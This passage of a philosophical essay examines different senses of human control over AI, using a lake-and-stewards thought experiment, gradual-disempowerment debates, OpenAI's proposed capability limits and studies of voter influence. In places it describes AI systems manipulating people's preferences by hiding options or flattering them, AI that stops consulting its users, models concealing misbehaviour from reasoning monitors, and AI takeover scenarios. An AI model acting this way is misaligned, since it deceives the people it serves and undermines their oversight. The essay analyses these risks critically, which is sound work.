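In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes between two kinds of success. As Keleher explains in *Sen and Nussbaum* (2014), a person has "realised agency success" when their aims come about, whatever part they played. They have "instrumental agency success" only if they helped to bring this about. For example, someone might want peace in two countries but take part in the peace process of only one. If the fighting stops in both, they have realised success in both but instrumental success only where they took part.

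Keleher argues that the weaker kind should not be called agency at all. If Alex wants a chocolate cake and Bailey accidentally bakes one by using the wrong cake mix, Alex gets the cake without exercising any power.

Sen also describes an intermediate case, which he calls effective freedom, in which other people exercise control, but they do what we would choose, because we would choose it. Keleher compares this to carrying out a dead person's will. Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) discusses Sen's example of an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because the patient didn't want it, although they think withholding it makes recovery less likely.

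Pettit argues that people are free in this way only if their preference would prevail whatever it was, which rules out the case of the AI with a fixed goal for the lake. He adds that whether it prevails mustn't depend on anyone's favour, and Sparrow worried that under a friendly superintelligence it would.

### Stewards that never ask

Suppose the households' stewards become so good at prediction that they stop asking questions. Every spring, each steward works out how its household would divide the catch between eating, selling and restocking if the family discussed it, and divides it that way. If the family's wishes changed, the steward would notice and act differently. The household has outcome satisfaction, counterfactual control and what Sen calls effective freedom, even though nobody in it has thought about the catch for years.

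The family did not make this decision itself. If its members had talked it over, they might have learned why restocking costs so much, or that the younger daughter hates fishing and would rather leave. Even if the steward predicted all of this correctly, the family still doesn't know it, and couldn't explain to a neighbour why its share of the lake is run the way it is.

Some questions also have no answer for a steward to predict. When three equal blocs of households disagreed about the reed beds, the hatchery and the visitors, the winner depended on the order of the votes. A steward asked to do what the households "would choose" would have to pick that order, and so would make the decision itself.

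Even small errors become a problem when nobody checks. If each steward makes fifty decisions a year and gets 98 percent of them right, the hundred stewards together make a hundred mistakes a year. Households that took part in the decisions would catch some of these. The error rate may also grow, because a steward learns how its household decides by watching it decide. If the household stops making decisions for ten years, the steward has to rely on evidence that is ten years old.

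Still, a household that had to approve everything would soon tire of its steward. Keleher argues that nobody's life would improve if they had to choose between a truck and a van for every letter they posted. Sen worries that too many trivial choices would cost people the option of "leading a peaceful and unbothered life". A household can reasonably tell its steward to handle the small matters and ask about the large ones. It has then chosen the arrangement, though not each decision made under it. Pettit calls something similar virtual control, where people leave an arrangement alone because it suits them but would revise it if it stopped doing so. This reasoning doesn't justify a steward that decides on its own to stop asking.

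### Tracking and tracing

Writers on "meaningful human control" have also asked how much a machine can do by itself and still be under human control. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report on British weapons, and that nobody has yet found a definition everyone accepts.

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires a system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that the outcome always be traceable to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. They draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in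 which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own.

Tracking requires more of a steward than accurately predicting what its household wants. A steward might notice that its household always wants a smaller catch after a cold winter, without knowing that this is because cold winters kill young fish. Its predictions would be accurate until a cold winter did the fish no harm. A steward that responded to the household's reason would let the household fish normally that year.

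But a steward could meet both conditions and still never ask its household anything. It could respond to all the household's reasons, and its actions could be traced to an engineer at the company that built it. The engineer would then be answerable for what happened to the fish, though nobody in the household would have decided anything. Since the tracing condition requires at least one human, it is closer to control by some humans than to control by each. That makes sense for weapons, where the fear is that a machine will kill people and no one will be responsible, but it is a weak guarantee for people who want to run their own lives.

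Liu and Xu ask for more. They would let AI handle low-risk routine work alone, have humans supervise its proposals in moderately risky work, and leave final decisions to people in high-risk cases such as robotic surgery. They also want people to set the goals of AI systems. This is a sensible way to use limited human attention, but risk isn't the only reason people want to decide things themselves. The daughter would presumably want to decide whether she stays on the lake, even though her choice hardly affects public safety.

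### Wanting what one gets

The households could also become more satisfied because their wishes had changed to fit the outcome. Suppose they again want 8,000 fish and a doctor, but have the AI whose fixed goal is 10,000 fish. It could fill their news with stories of ruined lakes and never mention that a doctor is available. If they came to want 10,000 fish, they would get what they wanted without the AI changing its plans.

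Lukes and Haglund describe several ways that power can shape what people want. Censorship can mislead people about what is possible or what is going on, and other influences can trick or dominate their will. People may also lower their hopes to what seems achievable, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Lukes and Haglund complain that writers who treat all wants alike as "preferences" avoid the question of which wants are really a person's own.

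Pettit argues that getting what you want is not enough for freedom, because if it were, a prisoner could become free by learning to prefer the cell. Similarly, if getting what we want were enough for control, humanity could keep control of its future by learning to like whatever AI systems did with it.

People's wants can change this way without anyone planning it. If developers reward an AI for keeping its users satisfied, it may learn to change what they want, if that is easier than providing it. In relative disempowerment, people with no say in the economy might gradually stop wanting one, without any encouragement. Lukes and Haglund note that the philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote about the fox and the grapes, denies that power can produce such adaptation. Whether he is right hardly matters for the question of control, because people who have stopped wanting influence still don't have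 any. A survey that found them content would be weak evidence about who was in charge.

All wants come from somewhere, including parents, friends and advertising, so anyone who declares that other people's wants aren't really their own may just be replacing those wants with ones they prefer. Lukes and Haglund cite Thomas Frank's account of Kansas, in which small farmers proudly vote "themselves off their land", to illustrate how the powerful can shape beliefs. Some of those farmers may have known they would lose their land and cared more about something else. Lukes and Haglund accept that nobody can judge people's interests without making value judgements.

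One partial test is whether people still want something after learning how they came to want it. If the households discover that the AI hid the doctor's offer and still prefer 10,000 fish, there is good reason to call the preference their own, but not if they are furious and go back to wanting 8,000. The test fails if the AI has influenced them so thoroughly that they approve of the influence too. Such thorough influence is harder to achieve when the households regularly argue with one another, unless the AI has already persuaded all of them.

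### Does it matter who decides?

Suppose that people's wants are their own and that AI systems satisfy them. Is anything still missing if the people didn't decide?

In Keleher's example, armed supporters of a candidate force a voter to vote for that candidate, as she already intended to do. Something has plainly gone wrong even though she votes as she meant to, so getting the right result isn't all that matters. But the example doesn't show that authorship is valuable, because the armed supporters threatened her, whereas the stewards threaten nobody.

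The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen gave too much importance to activity, as if a life went well only when people achieved everything in it through their own choices and effort. Pettit agrees that this criticism would be damaging if it were accurate, but he replies that Sen requires only that people's preferences be in control, and that others can do the work. If Pettit is right, stewards that never ask may leave their households with most of what Sen cares about, as long as the households don't depend on the stewards' favour.

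A better argument for valuing authorship in itself is that some good things consist partly in deciding. A steward may predict that its household would forgive a neighbour's debt, and cancel it. The neighbour no longer owes anything, but the household hasn't forgiven the debt. Promises, apologies and perhaps self-government also require people to decide for themselves, even if someone else could produce the same effects. This gives people a reason to make some decisions themselves, but very little reason to make routine ones, such as how to route the post.

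The argument for authorship as a safeguard applies to more cases. Suppose an AI that serves people well has a 5 percent chance of stopping in each decade. If people can't correct it, the chance that it still serves them well after a century is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 percent. If they stay involved enough to correct four out of five failures, the risk of an uncorrected failure falls to 1 percent a decade, and that chance rises to about 90 percent.

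These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm that people do. If people's own decisions added a 4 percent risk of disaster in each decade, the total would be back at 5 percent, and their involvement would not have reduced the risk. If the AI were more reliable, their involvement would increase it. So authorship is useful as a safeguard only if people make fewer serious mistakes than they correct.

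Someone could go further and deny that authorship matters at all. Valenciano and colleagues argue that success is a better basis than decisiveness for judging voting rules. They quote Moberg, who saw little sign that governments at Nice wanted to be decisive. The governments wanted to protect their essential interests alongside like-minded countries, whether or not their own votes were pivotal. That is probably true of most voters too. But the governments at Nice all expected to keep their votes, so they could care mainly about results.

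Nyholm doubts that control is always good. Chin and colleagues summarise his 2022 paper as arguing that self-control is usually good but control over others can be slavery, so some forms of control over AI might not be good either. Vacek replied in 2023 that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable. Nyholm's comparison is strongest if people can wrong an AI system, as they can wrong a slave. Even then, it is an argument against controlling AI, not against people deciding how to live. A slaveholder who frees his slaves no longer controls them but can still direct his own affairs. Chin and colleagues likewise think humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI.

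A future that humans didn't control could also go well for them. Small children don't run their families, and many are happy and well looked after. An AI that understood people and cared about them might give them longer and healthier lives than they would have had alone, and plenty of day-to-day freedom. In Barry's terms, people's success would be close to 1 and their decisiveness close to 0. Anyone who recommends such a future has to argue that this luck would last. Children can usually count on it because their parents love them, and they need it only until they grow up.

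## How do arguments about aligned AI move from one sense to another?

An argument that moves from one kind of control to another needs a premise connecting the two. Readers may not notice when that premise is missing, because the word "control" stays the same. They can check by numbering the steps and noting which kind of control each one is about.

One inference is that if AI systems gain power, humans lose it. Bales points out that most writers on AI takeover have tried to show that AI systems might seize vast amounts of power, but have paid much less attention to whether this would disempower people.

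By the power that AI systems might gain, Bales means roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal, such as money or useful technology. This is close to what philosophers call power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. Power-over is a relation between two parties. One has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. The inference uses both:

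1. AI systems gain power. (Power-to: they can do more than before.)
2. So humans lose power. (They can do less than before, or AI systems have power over them.)

An AI system can gain power-to, the ability to do things, without anyone else losing any. If a steward learns to forecast storms, the household can still do everything it could before. The household loses power only if the steward can now coerce it or takes something it needs.

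The missing premise depends on which of Bales's three forms of disempowerment the speaker means. Domination requires AI systems that could push people around with impunity, which Bales finds plausible if the systems are very capable and numerous and run crucial military and economic systems. Incapacitation would also require them to cut people off from what they need to live well, and disenfranchisement would require them to displace humans from shaping civilisation. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, and he calls the case for expecting such empowerment speculative. He guesses that AI systems won't seek power insatiably.

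### If every AI does what its user intends

A more hopeful argument has a similar gap:

1. Every AI system does what its user intends. (Each user controls a tool.)
2. No user intends humanity to lose control of the future. (A wish that each user has.)
3. So humans remain in control of the future. (Collective control.)

The hundred obedient stewards that depleted the lake are a counterexample. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more generally that alignment "does not generally compose", meaning that AI systems can each be aligned and still form a harmful group. He cites work by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents got better at achieving their goals while becoming less aligned.

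The strongest version of the argument adds AI advisers that would foresee the trouble. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, starts by observing that a few dozen people run the dominant states and the leading AI companies. If developers had solved alignment, those people could have truthful, superintelligent assistants warn them that they were heading for catastrophe. They would want to keep their power, and they would be few enough to make a deal. The notes conclude, as a guess, that scenarios where all humans lose power despite solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Duvenaud credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the related point that AI agents aligned to a person or organisation would naturally start working on the problem on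 their behalf.

Written out, the argument now runs:

1. Leaders have AI advisers that do what they intend and tell them the truth. (Control of a tool.)
2. The advisers warn them in time that they are about to lose power. (Knowledge, which is not yet control.)
3. The leaders act on the warning and keep their agreements with one another. (Steering by a few people.)
4. So those leaders remain in control. (Control by some humans.)

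This is a much better argument, but it concludes only that some humans remain in control. The notes state this openly and predict that power will become very concentrated. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the danger that fully aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which by definition pursues human goals, will pursue bad ones if the relevant humans are thoughtless or malicious. "Human goals" suggests everybody's goals, but it may mean only those of the few people who control the AI.

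The argument extends to collective control only if the leaders share decision-making with everyone else, or if ordinary people have their own advisers and a way to act together on the advice. Duvenaud doubts that advisers would be enough, arguing that even fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour.

The leaders' agreement is also less secure than it looks. According to the notes, they will probably be in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, where each side could gain by cheating once but would then lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. In an invented example, each side gets 3 in every round of cooperation, while a side that cheats gets 5 that round and both get 1 in every round after. If there is a 50 percent chance of another round after each one, cooperating and cheating both have an expected total of 6. Cooperation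 is the better choice only if another round is more likely than that. In a race that one side might win outright, cheating could prevent the next round, and the prospect of future cooperation would then do little to deter it.

### Who is the AI's user?

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, responds to the appeal to future AI advisers. He says alignment researchers often tell him that aligned AI will solve the problem later, or else humanity is doomed anyway. He is tempted to reply that they plan to keep humans in control by having humans do exactly what AI tells them, but he admits that this is a strawman.

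In his considered reply, Kulveit asks what the AI's principal would be, meaning the party on whose behalf it acts. The more capable an AI system is, the more likely it is that a powerful company or government created it, through a complicated process that no one person directs. That process would determine the principal. By the time superintelligent AI arrives, weaker AI will already have spread through the institutions that build it and made people less important there. Individuals would first have to gain much of the power that states and companies now hold before each could be the principal of such an AI, as people tend to imagine when they picture a faithful personal representative running in their own garage.

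Kulveit extends this to the people at the top in a response to the notes. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than they control it. If the US government's AI systems were aligned to the government, he argues, humans would end up with no real power in the state, and officials would merely approve what the systems did. If the systems were aligned to the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. The reply to Kulveit was that officials would presumably see this coming and change the AI's goals, and that an AI that really served the state should also pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

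Kulveit is right that "every AI does what its user intends" is unclear when the user is an institution. But he hasn't shown that leaders would lose control merely because they are constrained now. Today, the constraints on a president come largely from other people, such as voters, judges and civil servants, so those constraints are part of how humans control the state. This would change if AI systems enforced the institution's rules after those people had gone.

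Intent alignment doesn't guarantee a warning, either. The notes describe a world where people prefer AI that flatters them, companies sell it to them, and governments want AI that justifies their policies. An AI that kept quiet in that world would be doing what its users wanted. According to the notes, this scenario is more convincing than expected, though still not a major threat. The counterargument is that AI has to be truthful where people can check it, that this honesty may well carry over to other matters, and that a company's staff have good reason to want truthful models for themselves. This argument is stronger for claims that people can check soon than for a warning about who will have power in thirty years.

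The two sides also disagree about what control is for. The notes suggest that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's "effective control of the situation", and elsewhere judge decisions by whether they are good for humans or what humans would have wanted. This treats control as outcome satisfaction, while Kulveit asks whether anyone still has the power to decide, so each can be right about the kind of control they mean.

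The original argument could still hold under a stronger definition of alignment. Kulveit says that the danger does depend on misalignment if "aligned" means that AI carries out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another participant claimed that corrigibility would solve the problem, but only in a different sense of the word from Christiano's. These definitions may make the conclusion follow, but they also make the premise much harder to satisfy, and training a chatbot to follow instructions doesn't satisfy it.

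Großmann warns against judging alignment by outcomes. If every harmful result proved that the AI was misaligned, no evidence could count against the claim that aligned AI keeps people safe. His example is an AI system that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. This system would have been aligned by the standards and knowledge of the time, even if Transformers later did severe harm. Großmann proposes setting the alignment target in advance, much as negligence law judges an action by what people could have known when they took it.

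### From what people want to what they command

Kulveit and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that humans could lose power even if developers can align individual AI systems with their intentions. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and other large systems now broadly give humans what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will. (Outcome satisfaction.)
2. Humans keep these systems aligned deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human labour and thought. (Influence as a cause of outcome satisfaction.)
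3. If the systems rely on people less, people will be less able to align them, and the results may drift away from what people want. (Loss of influence, then of outcome satisfaction.)
4. Where the systems already reward results that are bad for humans, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. (Outcome satisfaction.)
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others. (Both.)
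6. If the systems become increasingly misaligned, humans will probably end up disempowered, "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". (From outcome satisfaction to influence.)

The meaning changes in the last claim, because alignment in their broad sense depends on whether people get what they want, whereas disempowerment depends on what people can command and influence. Chin and colleagues treat disempowerment, as described in this paper and in Bales's, as similar to losing control over what people desire. But either misalignment or disempowerment can occur without the other. The households that ruined their lake had all the influence over the result, though none of them wanted it. An economy could also satisfy people who had no say in it.

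The claim about institutions' reliance on people's work is supposed to connect people's influence with their good treatment. If institutions stopped needing that work, people would lose both. Because one change would cause both losses, the argument is much stronger than the definitions alone would suggest.

But the argument works only if nothing else would keep institutions serving people. Kulveit and colleagues do claim that institutions' alignment with people has been stable only because institutions needed human participation. A commenter on Kulveit's post offered some support from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book about how rulers stay in power. A government that needs skilled workers will fund schools and roads, whereas one that gets its money from gold deposits near its ports doesn't have to.

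Another commenter asked why, in that case, modern economies support so many people who don't contribute to them. Someone answered that contributors care about non-contributors, such as their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this, since a retired parent would be relying on a working child's bargaining power, and nobody would have a working child if AI did all the work. But the example is equally good evidence that people with power look after others out of affection, which might continue if humans still commanded the AI. It therefore doesn't show whether reliance is the only thing that protects people.

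The notes propose other protections. Humans would still own capital, and a government could tax any income of AI systems at more than 50 percent. Humans would also have most of the money to spend on books, films and other culture, so producers would have to please them.

Kulveit calls the general pattern a shell game. When he says that people will lose economic power, someone replies that the state will redistribute income. When he says that the state will have less reason to care about people, they reply that democratic values will prevent this. When he doubts those values will last, they propose an economic or political solution. He thinks each answer is reasonable on its own, but that all the systems would be under strain at once because none of them would need people as much.

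Kulveit also replies more specifically that taxes and property rights require a state to enforce them, so more of the burden of protecting people would fall on the state. The reply in the notes is that property already depends entirely on the state. Kulveit also argues that culture largely creates consumers' preferences, so having the money to buy what they want doesn't give them control over what they want. Bales recognises a similar possibility, in which AI systems influence civilisation by shaping human beliefs. He doesn't count this as disenfranchisement but says it raises similar issues.

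Kulveit uses His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, as an example of income that is someone's in name only. Medieval kings had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the money, but today's king has hardly any. One commenter objected that kings didn't lose their powers gradually and quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II lost his throne, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining power peacefully, with those examples in mind. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent AI takeover in a few countries followed by surrender elsewhere. The objection weakens the analogy, but not the point that a title can outlast the power that came with it.

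### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes a different part of the argument. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper together with a scenario by Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. In his view, both describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because they include only positive feedback, where each change reinforces the next, and no negative feedback to slow the process.

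Jedlička argues that people react to how they interpret a situation, and can react before anything has happened. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. The expectation of advanced AI could likewise produce coalitions, political demands and serious conflict. He calls a break in society caused by this anticipation a "social singularity", and thinks it could redirect or reverse AI development.

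Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, so the charge that they overlook it is partly unfair. They ask whether humans would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They also expect competition to displace those who hold out. But their answer is mostly about incentives, and Jedlička is right that organised groups sometimes act against the incentives around them.

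His criticism matters most for the claim that people will lose their influence as institutions come to need them less. That claim holds only if people lose their influence before they use it to stop the process. A slow process gives them time to understand what is happening, as *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues, but their bargaining power shrinks while they wait to organise. If it fell by 10 percent a year, they would have 59 percent of it left after five years and only 12 percent after twenty.

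Protest depends partly on the same need for people that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A commenter on Kulveit's post recalled that crowds in Belarus protested after Alexander Lukashenko's disputed election but did not sway the country's rulers, apparently because the protesters had nothing to bargain with. Many of Jedlička's historical lessons come from periods when armies and industries needed large numbers of people, so his case is convincing for the early stages but weaker for a time when AI could do nearly everything.

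People who successfully oppose a plan for AI may still not steer the outcome. Two large movements could block each other's plans and leave everyone with a result that neither proposed. Jedlička himself expects futures that branch and change direction suddenly, and he doesn't promise that anyone will direct them.

### "We never had control"

If nobody directs the future now, it seems odd to worry that AI will stop people from doing so. In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward Lee answers no, on the grounds that "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have."

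He begins by asking who "we" are. He finds it absurd that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything, and the alternatives, such as Silicon Valley engineers or Wall Street investors, are not humanity. He then compares steering technology to driving a car while the map keeps changing, because each new technology alters the society that must decide what to do next.

After forty years of writing software, Lee came to reject what he calls digital creationism, the belief that technology results from deliberate design. He thinks technology evolves along with its users. Existing tools and code heavily influence the variations programmers introduce, and the surrounding culture determines which ones spread. He suggests that teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did.

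A commenter on Kulveit's post doubted in a similar way that anyone had ever planned a large social change successfully, and remarked that Karl Marx wouldn't have been very happy with the Soviet Union. Robin Hanson, who compared humans among robots to retirees, has likewise written about cultural drift, in which a society's values change without anyone having chosen the change. As a reason not to worry about AI, the argument would be:

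1. Humanity has never directed where technology and culture go. (Collective control and steering.)
2. Nobody can lose what they never had.
3. So AI can't take control away from humans. (Control of every kind.)

The conclusion does not follow, because people could lose other kinds of control besides collective steering. A person who can decide where to live and what work to do has some control over their own life, whether or not humanity has a plan. The argument also does not show that people lack influence. If teenagers shaped Facebook, then humans shaped it, though none of them was steering. AI systems could take over that influence by becoming the main users of a technology as well as its designers.

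Lee thinks people have some collective control. He says they can still "nudge the process" through incentives, education and penalties, and that gentle nudging can turn even a supertanker. A ship that turns by one degree will be about 17 kilometres from its old course after 1,000 kilometres. So "never had control" can only mean that people never had very much, and a small amount may be well worth keeping. Roland, whom Jedlička cites, gives people a larger role. He argues in *War and Technology* (2016) that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

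One of Lee's own examples also shows how people could lose something they never controlled. He quotes the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that builders in Brittany copied the fishing boats that came back, so the sea really designed the boats. But badly made boats usually sank with their crews on board, so the sea selected boats that kept fishermen alive, whether or not any builder had thought about safety. If the boats sailed without crews, the sea would still select those that stayed afloat, but they would no longer have to protect anybody. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim about culture, which until now has had to keep people alive and productive to survive.

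### Competition and common limits

The OpenAI statement of November 2026 accepts that aligned AI might still be beyond human control, so it doesn't rely on every system doing what its user intends. It offers competition and common limits instead:

1. Competition between AI developers gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. (Influence spread among many people and companies.)
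2. Common limits stop developers from building superintelligence that people can't control. (Steering the industry as a whole.)
3. So humanity keeps control of its own future. (Collective control.)

These two means conflict. Competition disperses power because no developer can tell its rivals what to do, but a common limit works only if somebody can tell them all what to do. Keeping everyone within the limit also becomes harder as the number of developers grows. If each one independently has a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 77 percent with five developers and 36 percent with twenty. Lee thinks that breaking up technology monopolies could make matters worse by speeding up the variations that nobody controls.

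Having many developers has advantages too. If one of twenty breaks the rules, the other nineteen may be capable enough to contain it, whereas a sole developer would have no rivals who could stop it.

OpenAI proposes limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, while letting developers compete on everything else. The limit could change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind careless ones. As an example, OpenAI cites its own decision in September to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards. The problem it describes is real, although a company that has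 paused also benefits if its rivals must pause.

The company suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which describes how well a language model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can monitor what the model is doing. This may be hard to enforce. Großmann cites evidence that training models against monitors of their reasoning can encourage them to conceal misbehaviour.

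Even if the limits worked perfectly, the conclusion about humanity would need the premise that humanity sets them. OpenAI writes that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it doesn't describe a procedure for deciding, and it ends by calling for a commitment from every frontier lab. If a handful of companies agreed on the standards among themselves, those companies would be in control. Everyone else might be safer but would have no part in the decision. The argument therefore needs some public body that can set the limits, change them and make developers in rival countries obey.

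The proposed limits also address only one route to losing control. They restrict how intelligent a system may be, but not how many copies of it companies use or which jobs they give it. Gradual disempowerment requires AI that does most work more cheaply than people, and such AI might not need to be beyond human understanding. Every developer could stay within the limits while employers and governments came to need people less.

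### Did the different kinds of control use to go together?

A writer who has used "human control" loosely might reply that these distinctions never used to matter much. Until recently, nobody could bring in a harvest or raise an army without other people's work, so those people had enough influence to get some of what they wanted. People also had to make most decisions themselves because machines couldn't.

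Even without AI, people have often had one kind of control and lacked another. Enslaved people did essential work but had almost no say. Swiss men voted in national referendums for more than a century before Swiss women could, in 1971. Before then, saying that the Swiss people controlled their country would have been true of some of the people and false of half the adults. Such loose wording did harm because it made women's exclusion easier to overlook.

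Before AI, people could take for granted that some human was making the decisions, so saying that humans were in control added very little. The dispute was about which humans. AI makes it possible that no human is deciding, and it could also weaken the links that gave people who weren't in charge some influence.

AI wouldn't break all these links at the same time. People can already get a result they like without deciding on it, by accepting a recommendation they haven't thought about. A ruler could do without human soldiers once AI was good enough at fighting and guarding, even if it couldn't run a hospital. AI would have to take over most work to separate people's prosperity from their bargaining power across a whole economy, and that hasn't happened. A vague sentence about human control may do little harm when it describes the present, because employers and governments still depend on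 people, but it is much riskier in a forecast about a time when they no longer do.

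## Which kinds of control can be measured, and what do the measurements show?

Forecasts about losing control would be easier to check if researchers knew how much control people have today. Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose influence as institutions stop needing human work, suggest what to track. They warn that the tracking will be difficult, partly because researchers often have no outside standard for judging how well an economy or a culture serves people.

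"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes economic, cultural and political indicators. The economic ones include workers' share of GDP, AI's share as a separate category, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. The cultural ones include how much widely consumed content people create, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become. The political ones include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security, and how effectively democratic procedures influence outcomes.

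| Indicator | What it mostly captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share of GDP | Workers' influence share | Whether the rest goes to other humans or to AI |
| AI share of GDP | AI's influence share, if AI controls the income | Whether humans direct the AI |
| Major decisions that AI mostly makes | Authorship by managers | Who could overrule the AI |
| Popular culture that people create | Creators' influence share | Who decides what audiences see |
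| Complexity of legislation | Whether people can understand the law, which they need to do before they can usefully intervene | Whether they could change it |
| Effect of votes on policy | Collective control | Whether voters' wishes are their own |

Most of these indicators measure influence share, and the labour share has the longest record. It has so far stayed at around 60 percent in the United States, but it could fall a long way without reducing humans' share of income. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers get 60 and human owners of capital get 40. AI then takes over enough work to reduce the workers' income to 40, so the labour share falls to 40 percent. Humans still receive all 100 if the other 20 goes to human shareholders, but only 80 if it goes to AI agents that keep their own earnings.

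An AI share of GDP would distinguish these cases only if it counted the income that AI systems control. National accounts have no such category, so there is no official figure. If statisticians instead counted everything that AI produces, the number would be a poor measure of influence. The stewards on the lake catch every fish, so the AI share of the catch is 100 percent, but they catch nothing without a household's orders.

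The share of decisions that AI makes is closer to measuring authorship, though it depends heavily on how people count decisions. If an AI system reduces 200 possible suppliers to three and a manager picks one, a survey would probably record a human decision, even though the AI ruled out 197 suppliers. Judging human control over legislation by how clear the laws are raises a similar difficulty. Tax law was hard to follow long before AI, and a one-line law telling ministers to do whatever an AI system recommended would be clear even though it handed their decisions to the AI.

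The effect of votes on policy comes closest to collective control. Political scientists have tried to measure this effect for decades, and their disagreements show that it is hard to measure even when only humans are involved.

### Getting your way and making a difference

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to distinguish between what Americans got from the government and what they caused it to do. They used 1,779 questions about whether people favoured a proposed policy change, taken from national surveys between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile. They also recorded where interest groups stood and whether the government adopted the proposal within four years.

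Taken alone, support among people on middle incomes predicted adoption quite well. In the results, which Bashir (2015) reprints, this group's coefficient was 0.64. The coefficient measures how strongly adoption rose with the group's support. Gilens and Page then put all the groups into one model, which estimates the effect of each group's support while holding the others' constant. The coefficient for people on middle incomes fell to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. It was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups.

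Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. These citizens often got what they wanted, but only because affluent people wanted it too, which Gilens and Page called "democracy by coincidence". In Brian Barry's terms, their success was mainly luck. The study is a good model for research on AI because it doesn't treat citizens getting what they want as evidence that they are in charge.

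"Affluent" has a modest meaning here. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) points out that a family at the 90th percentile of income made just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers might earn in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they had found belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, whom their data couldn't isolate.

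The three groups of critics below all reanalysed Gilens's data. Their main objection is that people on middle and high incomes want very similar things. Across the 1,779 proposals, the two groups' support had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Gilens and Page attributed part of this to survey error and lowered the figure to 0.78, which is still high. When two groups nearly always want the same thing, there are few cases for estimating statistically whose wishes matter.

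To test how often the method would go wrong, Bashir generated artificial data with the same correlations but with true coefficients he chose himself, then checked whether the method recovered them. When he set the coefficient for middle incomes at about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method estimated it at practically zero in over 20 percent of trials. A true value of 0.03 was only about two and a half times as likely as 0.41 to produce the published result, which is weak support for saying that average citizens have no influence.

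The model also explained less than 10 percent of the variation in outcomes. When neither group favoured a change, it still happened 23 percent of the time. Something other than the preferences in the model determined most US policy in those years.

### Who won when they disagreed?

A simpler approach is to look only at the disagreements. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that a majority of people on middle incomes and a majority of the affluent were on the same side of 89.6 percent of the proposals. They disagreed on the other 185. Over 22 years, the affluent got their way on 98 of these (53 percent) and people on middle incomes on 87 (47 percent), a difference small enough to be chance.

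This is good evidence against the claim, common in the press, that the elite almost always wins. It is weaker evidence that the two groups had equal influence, because when most proposals fail, a group can win just by wanting nothing to change. The following counts come from Branham and colleagues' results.

| Who favoured the proposal | Adopted | Not adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle but not the affluent | 20 | 58 | 78 |
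| The affluent but not the middle | 40 | 67 | 107 |

The government adopted 60 of the 185 proposals. If it had ignored both groups and picked 60 at random, the middle would have won about 98 of the disagreements on average and the affluent about 87, because the middle was more often defending the status quo. The actual result was almost exactly the reverse, so the affluent seem to have had more influence than the near-even split suggests. Branham and colleagues report that proposals only the affluent favoured passed 37 percent of the time, against 26 percent for those only the middle favoured, a gap at the edge of statistical significance.

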